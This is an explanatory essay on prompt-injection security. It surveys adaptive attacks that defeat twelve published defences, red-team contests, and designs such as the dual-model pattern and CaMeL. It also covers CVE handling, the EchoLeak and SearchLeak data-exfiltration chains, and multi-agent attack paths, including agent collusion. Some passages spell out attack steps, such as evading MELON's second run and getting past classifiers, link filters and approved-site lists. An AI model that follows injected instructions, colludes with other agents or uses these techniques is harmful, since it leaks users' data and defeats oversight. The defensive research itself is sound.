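David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can reach the model can use all of its tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for the task. Monitoring also helps, since an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed tool calls may show up in the logs.

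### What SQL injection still teaches

David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because experienced web developers may expect a complete fix and stop worrying once they have installed a product that promises one. One reply is that the history of SQL injection contains useful lessons even if its fix does not work for prompt injection.

Dangerous input is harder to filter in English than in SQL. OWASP discourages programmers from relying on escaping dangerous characters even in SQL, where the list of such characters is short. English has no such list, and David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. Web developers would not accept a defence against SQL injection that failed once in a hundred tries. Willison argues that a detector which catches 99% of prompt injections has likewise failed, because an attacker's job is to find the other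 1%.

The comparison with SQL injection is most useful as a guide to designing the system around the model, though it misleads people about what the model itself can guarantee. Parameterised queries protect a database without making it any better at recognising malicious names. An agent's developers can add similar protection in the program around the model, and David C also recommends safeguards there that contain no language model.

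SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when the technique was already more than a decade old, and safer defaults became common only after years of breaches. David C fears that organisations now adding language models to most of their applications will repeat that experience.

### Teaching the model to resist

Many developers have nevertheless tried to strengthen the model. One approach trains it to rank its instructions, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a document or web page. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to ignore the lower-ranking instruction. A second approach keeps the weights unchanged and marks the text, for instance with special symbols around one kind of content. A third adds a filter, a separate model that labels each input or output as safe or unsafe.

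Such defences often looked excellent on lists of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, subjected twelve of them to adaptive attacks. Two of the twelve targeted jailbreaks, and attacks on those succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. The other ten targeted prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set trusted text apart | Over 95% success |
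| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Training on examples of injection | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% success |
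| Data Sentinel | A test model must repeat a secret key despite the input | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | A second run with a harmless request reveals tool calls that came from the document | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

On a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%.

In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to produce better candidates. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a set of cases that both methods attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

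The successful attacks show why the defences were weak. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request to keep the model working on it. One winning attack left the request in place and presented the harmful action as a step that had to come first. In the invoice office, a similar attack might be a note saying that the payment can go through only after someone updates the account record. An agent still trying to pay the invoice could then change the record as the thief wants.

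Filters have a similar difficulty, because real suppliers also change banks and often announce it on an invoice. The thief's sentence may match an honest supplier's word for word, in which case a filter that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks looked harmless in this way, and that a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many more legitimate documents. They still considered filters worthwhile against careless attackers.

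MELON detects prompt injection by running the agent twice, first as normal and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls, they probably came from instructions in those results, since the new request did not require them. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that tell the model to behave normally when its task is a summary.

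These success rates come from a demanding test in which the attackers had plenty of computing power and, against filters, saw the filter's confidence score after each try. The defences faced different sets of tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. But an adaptive test only has to show whether a determined attacker can get through, and none of the twelve defences kept such attackers out.

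### Contests and system cards

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The security company Gray Swan works with government institutes and AI developers to run a large public contest in *red-teaming*, which means testing a system by playing the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

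These numbers depend on what counted as an attempt and a success. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final answer. Every try counted as an attempt, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Both rules lower the success rate. On the other hand, contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a thief writing to the invoice office would have to guess.

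A model with a low average attack success rate can also be weak in specific scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which combined a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a fake control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that developers also need defences in the system around them.

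The contest has continued, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. It also lists a three-week public competition that pays people for successful injections against agents as companies deploy them.

Developers have automated prompt injection attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write injections while other models trained to resist them. The attacker earned a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. Without the second condition, a defender could become safe by refusing to do anything. On a copy of the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

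Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new attacks during training instead of using a fixed list of old ones, and that it protects only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over.

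The results appear in the *system cards* that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Failures fell from about one attack in 27 to one in 476. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, also failed more often on indirect attacks (3.77%) than on direct ones (about 0.05%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because an agent has to use the document that contains them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most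 robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

This is real progress, and it makes casual attacks much less likely to work. But OpenAI used the GPT-Red method both to train Astra and to produce the 99.79%, so the figure says little about an attacker with a different approach. It is also an average over single attacks, and a thief can send many invoices. If each attack succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeded would be

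1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0021 and n = 500, that is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack tends to resist similar ones. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card in which the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% over 200 attempts, whereas the formula predicts near certainty. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

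### Designing around a model that attackers can fool

The alternative is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the harm they can do. This usually means giving up some flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so it proposes agents that can do only certain kinds of task.

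The simplest safeguard is to ask a person before every important action. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) doubted that this would work, because people who see constant requests for approval learn to click "OK" without reading.

David C reports another simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would be allowed to do. The office would not let a stranger make bank transfers, so a model that reads strangers' emails should not have the transfer tool. The rule is easy to check and does not depend on trusting the model. Applied strictly, though, it would stop the office from automating any payments, since every payment starts with a document from outside. The office needs a way to pass an amount from the model that reads invoices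 to the part that pays them, without letting the invoice otherwise influence what happens.

### Two models and a controller

Willison's 2023 proposal, the *dual-model pattern*, does this with two language models and a *controller*, which is ordinary software. The *privileged model* can request tools but receives only trusted text, such as the clerk's request. The *quarantined model* processes untrusted text but has no tools. The controller passes work between the models and keeps the untrusted text in named variables.

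Suppose a clerk asks the system to pay the latest invoice from the timber supplier:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the supplier's latest invoice. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`, but tells the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the account number and the total in `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the text of the invoice, runs the quarantined model and stores the two answers as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
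4. The privileged model asks for a transfer of `$VAR3` to `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the real values and sends the request to the bank.

The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot call tools. The privileged model never receives the line, so the line can't cause it to delete records or email the supplier list to somebody. The pattern provides *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data cannot add steps to what the agent does.

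The separation has to be complete. If the controller ever shows the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, an injection can travel with it. Willison allows one exception, for answers that ordinary code can check against a short fixed list, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other". He also admits that the pattern is complicated to build, that a single mistake can undo it, and that it makes the assistant less pleasant to use. The pattern also doesn't protect the clerk, because a summary displayed from the quarantined model may contain a persuasive request to copy confidential text into a website.

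Step 4 has a bigger weakness. The hidden line can't add a step, but it can make the quarantined model return the thief's account number as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then carries out its original plan and sends the money to the thief.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this weakness in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to address it. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the timber invoice, the plan might look like this:

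```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("timber supplier")
account = ask_reader("Find the account number", invoice)
total   = ask_reader("Find the total", invoice)
send_transfer(to=account, amount=total)
```

The planner writes these lines before anyone opens the invoice. `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, and the plan can require the model's answer to have a particular form, such as an account number. An *interpreter*, which is an ordinary program, then executes the plan line by line and records the provenance of every value, meaning where it came from and what has been mixed into it. It marks `invoice` as coming from an outside email and gives `account` and `total` the same mark because they derive from `invoice`.

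*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on the system, explains that every value carries tags for its sources and for the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the system's name. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The office could write a policy that `send_transfer` accepts only account numbers from its own supplier records unless a clerk approves another. The hidden line can still change the value of `account`, but not the tag that shows its source, so the interpreter stops the transfer.

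A careful planner would avoid the problem by taking the account number from the office's records. The second line of the plan would become `account = look_up_account("timber supplier")`, and the transfer would go through without involving the clerk.

CaMeL's plan is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query. In both, the structure is fixed first, and untrusted text can only supply values. This gives the office a guarantee that doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is, provided that the interpreter has no bugs, the policies are right and the clerk's original request was trustworthy.

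The guarantee does not ensure that the data is true. If the thief inflates the total on an invoice, the reader may copy it accurately, and the interpreter will pass it along unless a policy compares it with the purchase order. A parameterised query has the same limit, since it will store a false name in a database.

Untrusted data can also affect which of the planner's allowed steps run. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice immediately if the reader finds it overdue, and otherwise to leave it until Friday. An attacker can hide a line in the invoice that makes the reader answer "overdue", which triggers immediate payment without adding anything to the plan. This does little harm if both branches are safe, but a great deal if one skips a check. Policy writers therefore have to assume that an attacker can select any branch.

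*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks with planted attacks, while maintaining "comparable task performance". The result covers only the kinds of task in that collection. A planner that can't see the documents struggles when the right steps depend on their contents. For example, it could not write a useful plan for "deal with whatever the supplier is asking for", because it can't see the supplier's request. The office would have to rephrase the instruction, give the job to a person or accept a weaker separation.

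Willison also highlights two drawbacks that the researchers admit. Somebody has to write the security policies and keep them up to date, and frequent approval requests wear users down. He sees an advantage in splitting the work between models. Because reading is easier than planning, a small model on the office's own computers could read the invoices, and the company that provides the planner would never see them.

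### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of *information-flow control*, an older technique that tracks data through a program and restricts where it may go. This technique addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's tax adviser problem because a tag stays with the information after someone opens the file.

Each value gets a trust level and a set of permitted readers. When a program computes a new value z from x and y, the labels combine:

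trust(z) = the lower of trust(x) and trust(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means that only people who may read both x and y may read z. If the office's agent writes an email using the timber supplier's invoice and a rival's price list, the email gets the invoice's low trust level, and only people allowed to see both documents may receive it. A check at the email tool would stop the agent from sending it to the timber supplier, even if a hidden instruction had caused the model to write it.

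The strictest guarantee is called *noninterference*. Let A(t, u) be the protected actions that a system takes when it receives trusted input t and untrusted input u. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every t and every pair u and u′,

A(t, u) = A(t, u′)

In other words, no change to the untrusted text can change a protected action. This would rule out the thief's attack completely. Hardy's compiler lacked this property, because a customer's text could determine where the company's authority applied. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, and worked out how it relates to this kind of integrity.

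Branches need special care under this definition. In the overdue example, the payment date depends on the reader's answer even though the transfer request contains no text from the invoice. A strict system therefore lowers the trust level of everything that happens inside a branch whose condition came from untrusted data. This accounts for this indirect influence, but it also blocks more legitimate actions.

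Trust labels are hard to apply inside a language model because its output may depend on any token it has read, and an outsider can't reliably tell which ones mattered. The safe choice is to give the whole output the lowest trust level of anything in the input. One email from a stranger then lowers the trust level of everything the model writes afterwards, until the program restarts it with clean text. The rule from Willison and Bista's discussion amounts to this coarse form of information-flow control. CaMeL lowers the trust level of less text because it gives the reader model one small job at a time and labels each answer separately.

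Full noninterference would also prevent the office from doing its work, since the amount it pays has to depend on the invoice. The office needs exceptions that allow a value to be trusted after it passes a check. Ordinary code might accept a total that exactly matches a purchase order, and a clerk might approve a new account number after phoning the supplier on a number already in the records. The first check holds up every honest invoice with an unexpected delivery charge, and the second takes up a clerk's time. If busy clerks skip the phone call, a thief no longer needs to fool the model and can write a convincing letter to the clerk instead.

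## Can flaws in a model be found, recorded and patched like software bugs?

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain phrase on an invoice makes the office's reader agent return the wrong account number about one time in fifty. If the fault were in the supplier form, the researcher would tell the software's maker, who would correct the faulty line, and every office with the old version would install the new one. Each of these steps is harder when the fault is in learned weights.

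Specialists call the process *vulnerability management* and divide it into discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response. Much of it depends on *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (CVE), a public list that gives each recorded flaw in a product its own number. Scanning programs look up the software versions on an organisation's computers and report which CVE numbers apply. The related *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE) lists general types of flaw, and the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10.

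Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, as ordinary software flaws do. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), listed four ways in which such flaws tend to differ from ordinary ones. Patches are harder to make and often only partial. Many systems stay vulnerable because their makers can't or won't fix them. A flaw may affect only one user's version of a model. Published attacks are less useful to criminals than they look. Both works came out before companies gave language models access to staff email, and some of their claims have held up better than others.

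### From discovery to response

Spring and colleagues expected *discovery* to change little, since academics were already finding flaws in models and publishing them. Counting the flaws is harder, because the CVE rules give two flaws separate numbers only if they can be fixed independently. If twenty phrases confuse the reader agent, nobody knows in advance whether one round of training would fix them all, so it is unclear whether the agent has one flaw or twenty.

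They tried the rules for assigning CVE numbers on two examples. One was a flaw in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which leaves classifiers open to adversarial examples. The other was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used object detectors. The rules seemed to call for a CVE number even for the flaw in gradient descent, but several analysts at CERT/CC preferred to record it as a type of weakness. No vendor owns gradient descent, and there was no complete fix.

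MITRE (2024), the organisation that leads the CVE programme, has since added prompt injection to the list of weakness types. The entry, *CWE 1427*, classifies it as a kind of command injection, closely related to SQL injection. Individual products that are open to prompt injection can also receive CVE numbers.

At *report intake*, someone has to decide how urgent a flaw is. Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent weakness with CVSS and got 10.0, the maximum, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case and a training method could end up in a self-driving car. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault. A flaw in a particular product is easier to score, but experts can still disagree. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored EchoLeak, an attack on its office assistant, at 9.3, while the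 US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Analysts also have more reports to handle. Spring and colleagues thought flaws in models would add at most several hundred entries a year to a list then growing by about 20,000. The list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025, and a Cisco engineer forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Most of these entries have nothing to do with learned weights, but the same analysts have to handle them.

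During *analysis*, an analyst looks for the cause, which in the supplier form was the line that joined the strings. A model has no such line, so the analyst usually has to look for ways to limit the damage instead. Spring and colleagues found that this works better for a specific model than for an algorithm. A building's owner could counter the T-shirt by requiring uniforms, or by switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to produce than a printed one.

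*Coordination* means telling everyone who has to act. Few developers disclose which model their products contain, and no register lists the products built on a given model. A researcher who finds a flaw in an invoice application may not know whether to tell its developer or the company that supplies the model.

Security researchers usually give a vendor time to prepare a fix before they disclose a flaw publicly, whereas machine learning researchers tend to publish immediately. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these customs would conflict, but couldn't say which would prevail. The researchers who found EchoLeak followed the security custom and waited about five months before publishing.

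The last stage is *response*, in which organisations find their vulnerable systems and fix them. A scanner that can identify an old web server usually can't tell which model a product contains. Even if an organisation knows that it has the faulty model, it still needs a fix to install.

### Retraining as a patch

The closest thing to a patch is to train the model further, for instance on invoices that contain the troublesome phrase, paired with the correct account numbers. This sometimes works well enough for a vendor to close a CVE entry. Apple addressed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its face recognition, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", but released no details.

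But the new training may not cover variants of the attack. Unlike a parameterised query, training corrects the model only on the examples it is shown and on inputs it happens to treat as similar, and no one can tell from the weights how far the correction extends. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winner of a competition to protect image classifiers against small alterations. It needed additional training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same types of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

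Patching a model is also difficult because all of its behaviour depends on the same weights, as the fall in accuracy shows. A reader agent that learns to distrust unfamiliar account numbers may start rejecting suppliers who really have changed banks. Lohn and Hoffman also cite early evidence that protection against one attack can make another easier. For example, a defence that stops people from hiding a tank in an image might help them make a tank appear where there is none. The vendor therefore has to retest the model on everything it does, and may decide that the repair isn't worth it. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, its main language model at the time, but decided not to correct the data and retrain the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

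A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for all customers at once, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers of open models cannot mitigate flaws after release. One of the detectors that the T-shirt fooled had been available since 2016. Unpatched software also stays in use for years, but its owners can install the vendor's patch whenever they choose. If someone has trained a downloaded model further, installing the vendor's new version would overwrite the weights they changed.

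Lohn and Hoffman saw a similar difficulty with models that adapt to each user, such as face recognition on a phone. A software vendor can send everyone the same patch and publish its cryptographic hash so that customers can check they have the genuine file. Neither works when every phone has slightly different weights. This concern applies less to the large assistants that have since become common, because many customers share one model on the provider's servers.

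### How many clean trials are enough?

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Given the same invoice, it can therefore return the right account number on one run and the wrong one on the next, so a flaw may appear in only a fraction of runs.

If the phrase in the researcher's report causes an error one time in fifty, an analyst who replays it ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong. The analyst may then dismiss a real flaw.

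The same problem returns after a repair. If the model still fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049. In other words, if the model still failed 1% of the time, a tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean trials in a row. Statisticians express this by putting the *95% upper bound* on the failure rate at about 1%. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n:

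| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Even a 1% failure rate could be too high for the office, since 1,000 invoices with the phrase would produce about ten wrong account numbers.

The calculation covers only the kind of input the tester used. Three hundred clean runs with the original phrase are little evidence about a new phrase, and an attacker can write a new one. Running the model without random choices makes its answers more repeatable but doesn't solve this problem. A tester can sample many phrases, but an attacker will look for the most effective phrase rather than a typical one.

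Microsoft (2025) distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Filters and further training are probabilistic, so their test results should be reported with the number of trials. In a later account of its work on Copilot, Microsoft wrote that reported behaviours "could no longer be reproduced" in multiple cases. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many times someone tried to reproduce them.

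### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, shows what a vendor can repair when one part of an attack depends on a model and the rest on ordinary software. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message. In Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the finders describe the chain:

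1. The email covered many topics that employees often ask about, such as leave and induction, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
2. Microsoft used a classifier to screen for prompt injections. The email got past it by never mentioning AI and by addressing its instructions to the human recipient.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address.
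4. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
5. The address was that of an image, so the employee's browser requested it automatically.
6. The browser could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker's server.

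Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. There was no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added ways to restrict Copilot's use of external messages.

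These changes mainly affect how data gets in and out. The link filter and the list of approved sites are ordinary code, so a programmer can find the gap, close it and check the result. The weakness in step 3 remained, because the model could still mistake an outsider's text for instructions. In July 2025, Microsoft called indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of current language models and said that it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

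A year later, another chain showed how much this approach depends on blocking every route by which data can leave. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link that pointed to Microsoft's own website and contained instructions for Copilot. When an employee clicked it, Copilot searched the mailbox and put an email's title into the address of an image. Copilot made such images harmless only after it had finished writing its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went through Bing, another approved site that would fetch outside addresses. Bing was on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025.

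SearchLeak, now CVE-2026-42824, differed from EchoLeak in that it needed a click and delivered its instructions through a link. But both attacks needed the model to follow an outsider's instructions and an approved site to carry the data out. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Microsoft had already fixed a Copilot attack in July 2024 that used a phishing email to make the assistant hide private data in a clickable link. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

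This record supports Lohn and Hoffman's expectation that patches would be partial and that many systems would stay vulnerable. In 2022 they fairly described most published attacks as unreliable demonstrations that ignored practical obstacles, but Aim Labs has since got past several working safeguards in a major commercial product. They also expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users. With EchoLeak it stayed with the vendor, because Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected a customer, and Microsoft fixed the flaw centrally.

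### What AI companies accept

A researcher can report a flaw to a company only if the company has a reporting channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%). About 40% ran a *bug bounty*, which pays for valid reports, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

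Those that did mention AI flaws disagreed about which ones to accept:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

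Companies were most willing to accept a report that described a familiar kind of damage, such as access to another customer's data. Eight companies excluded reports with no demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they expected from a model, and five excluded results that a tester could not reproduce. The last exclusion may rule out flaws that appear only one time in fifty.

The counts are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. The code editor Cursor, for example, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention such attacks. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see private bounty programmes or internal testing. Their results describe what an outside researcher can find out before reporting a flaw, which doesn't always match how the company will treat the report.

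### One system or two?

Some specialists think existing disclosure practice is enough. If a customer's records leak, the company should fix the leak whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not to models. On this view, a model's tendency to memorise data or misread altered inputs is a statistical property that application developers have to design around, and poisoned weights are a supply-chain problem for which other safeguards exist. The CVE programme's AI working group has similarly emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

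EchoLeak fits this view well because the useful repairs were in the application. But Apple repaired Face ID by improving the model itself, so that case fits badly. Surrounding code could have done the same job only by adding another check on who was holding the phone.

Other specialists want separate arrangements for AI, such as bounties with their own rules and dedicated centres to coordinate disclosure. They can point to OpenAI, which excludes model safety problems from its bug bounty on the grounds that they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". A process that ends with a patch is of little use to someone reporting such a problem. Several companies already direct these reports to a different address, and Google and Anthropic have run programmes specifically for abuse risks or jailbreaks.

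Sinha and colleagues oppose handling the two kinds of flaw separately. They argue that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and that separate teams would each miss attacks that combine both kinds. They also dispute the claim that unpatchable flaws make AI a special case, citing Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. The protocol is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace, so engineers make attacks harder, as they do with Spectre. For AI, Sinha and colleagues propose recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific case as a separate vulnerability, much as CWE and CVE already do.

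That answers the case for a separate system, but not the worry about what its records would mean. Unpatchable flaws are the exception in software, where most CVE entries lead to a fix. Spring and colleagues noted that every trained model they knew of was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences. Every released model would therefore have open entries, so the existence of an open entry wouldn't help the invoice office choose between models.

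The existing lists therefore seem adequate for flaws in products, as long as reports about models include more than a software report needs. For the troublesome phrase, the office would need to know which version of the model the researcher tested, how many trials the researcher ran, how many times the model failed, and whether other wordings also worked. It would also need advice it could follow before any retraining, such as taking account numbers only from its own records. Lohn and Hoffman recommended that disclosures include working attacks more often, because a customer whose model differs from the vendor's may have no other way to check whether it is affected. EchoLeak makes that advice riskier than it was in 2022, because a working attack on a widely used assistant could be used against every company that has the assistant.

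## Which attacks need more than one agent?

An attack on a group of agents doesn't always exploit the connections between them. When the timber invoice with the hidden line arrives, the reader agent, the orchestrator and the payments agent all handle it before any money leaves. But a single agent that could both read email and make transfers might pay the thief just as readily. If so, the weakness is in the model, and rearranging the agents won't help.

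In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security and proposed a test for whether an attack belongs to the interaction level. It does if the interaction between agents changes a security outcome, or if the property under attack exists only between agents. Agents that run on the same model can still count as separate, but one agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own answer counts as only one.

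### Where an attack starts and what it crosses

Yang and colleagues describe an attack by the attacker's starting position, the transitions it crosses and the harm at the end. There are four positions:

- An *outsider* controls content or services outside the system, like the thief who sends the invoice.
- A *user* works through an authorised interface, like a dishonest clerk.
- A *member* controls one or more of the agents. A supplier's agent that answers the orchestrator's questions over A2A could be one.
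- An *infrastructure* attacker controls something the agents share, such as the common memory or the program that routes messages.

Attackers in the same position can have different powers. One hostile member may only be able to send messages, while another can also write to the shared memory, so a threat model has to include both the attacker's position and its powers.

A *transition* is a point where information, authority or a decision passes from one part of the system to another. A single invoice could cross all six kinds:

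1. *Admission:* the office accepts the email and its attachment.
2. *Message transfer:* the reader agent sends the account number to the orchestrator.
3. *Stored state:* the orchestrator saves the number in the common memory, where it can affect later jobs.
4. *Delegated authority:* the orchestrator tells the payments agent, which can move money, to pay.
5. *Joint decision:* because the payment is large, two checking agents must both approve it.
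6. *Monitoring:* a separate program watches the process and can stop or reverse the transfer.

Each step can look correct to the agent that performs it. The reading agent has copied the invoice's contents, the orchestrator has passed on an account number, and the payments agent has followed an instruction from its usual source. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with *control-flow hijacking*, in which outside content travels through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces the request's origin and authority across the whole run.

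### Eight recurring paths

Most of the attacks in the review follow one or more of eight paths. The last column gives the number of works that Yang and colleagues list as primary evidence for each path. The lists are selective and some works appear in several, so the counts show only roughly how well researchers have covered each one.

| Path | What happens | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and combination | Inputs that look acceptable separately become harmful together | 10 |
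| Spread and persistence | A compromise reaches other agents or survives in memory | 11 |
| Routing and roles | The attacker changes who receives a message or who does which job | 7 |
| Collusion and group manipulation | Members coordinate secretly or steer a joint decision | 13 |
| Steering | Other agents or stored notes turn an agent away from its authorised goal | 4, all indirect |
| Leakage | Private information reaches an agent with no right to it | 11 |
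| Delegation | A request gains authority as agents pass it on | 10 |
| Shared resources | One participant blocks or exhausts something that others need | 1 |

One attack can follow several paths in turn. It might arrive in an email, persist in the shared memory, influence the two checking agents and then reach the payments agent. Yang and colleagues assembled this sequence from separate papers, and no single study demonstrates all of it.

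The evidence is thinnest for steering and shared resources. Steering is one of the most common settings in published evaluations, but an agent that changes course after talking to others hasn't necessarily been attacked. To show an attack, researchers have to specify which goal is protected and when a departure from it becomes unauthorised. For shared resources, the direct evidence is an attack in which blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent. Other studies show that uncooperative members slow a group down, but this doesn't establish that an attacker can deny service to everyone else.

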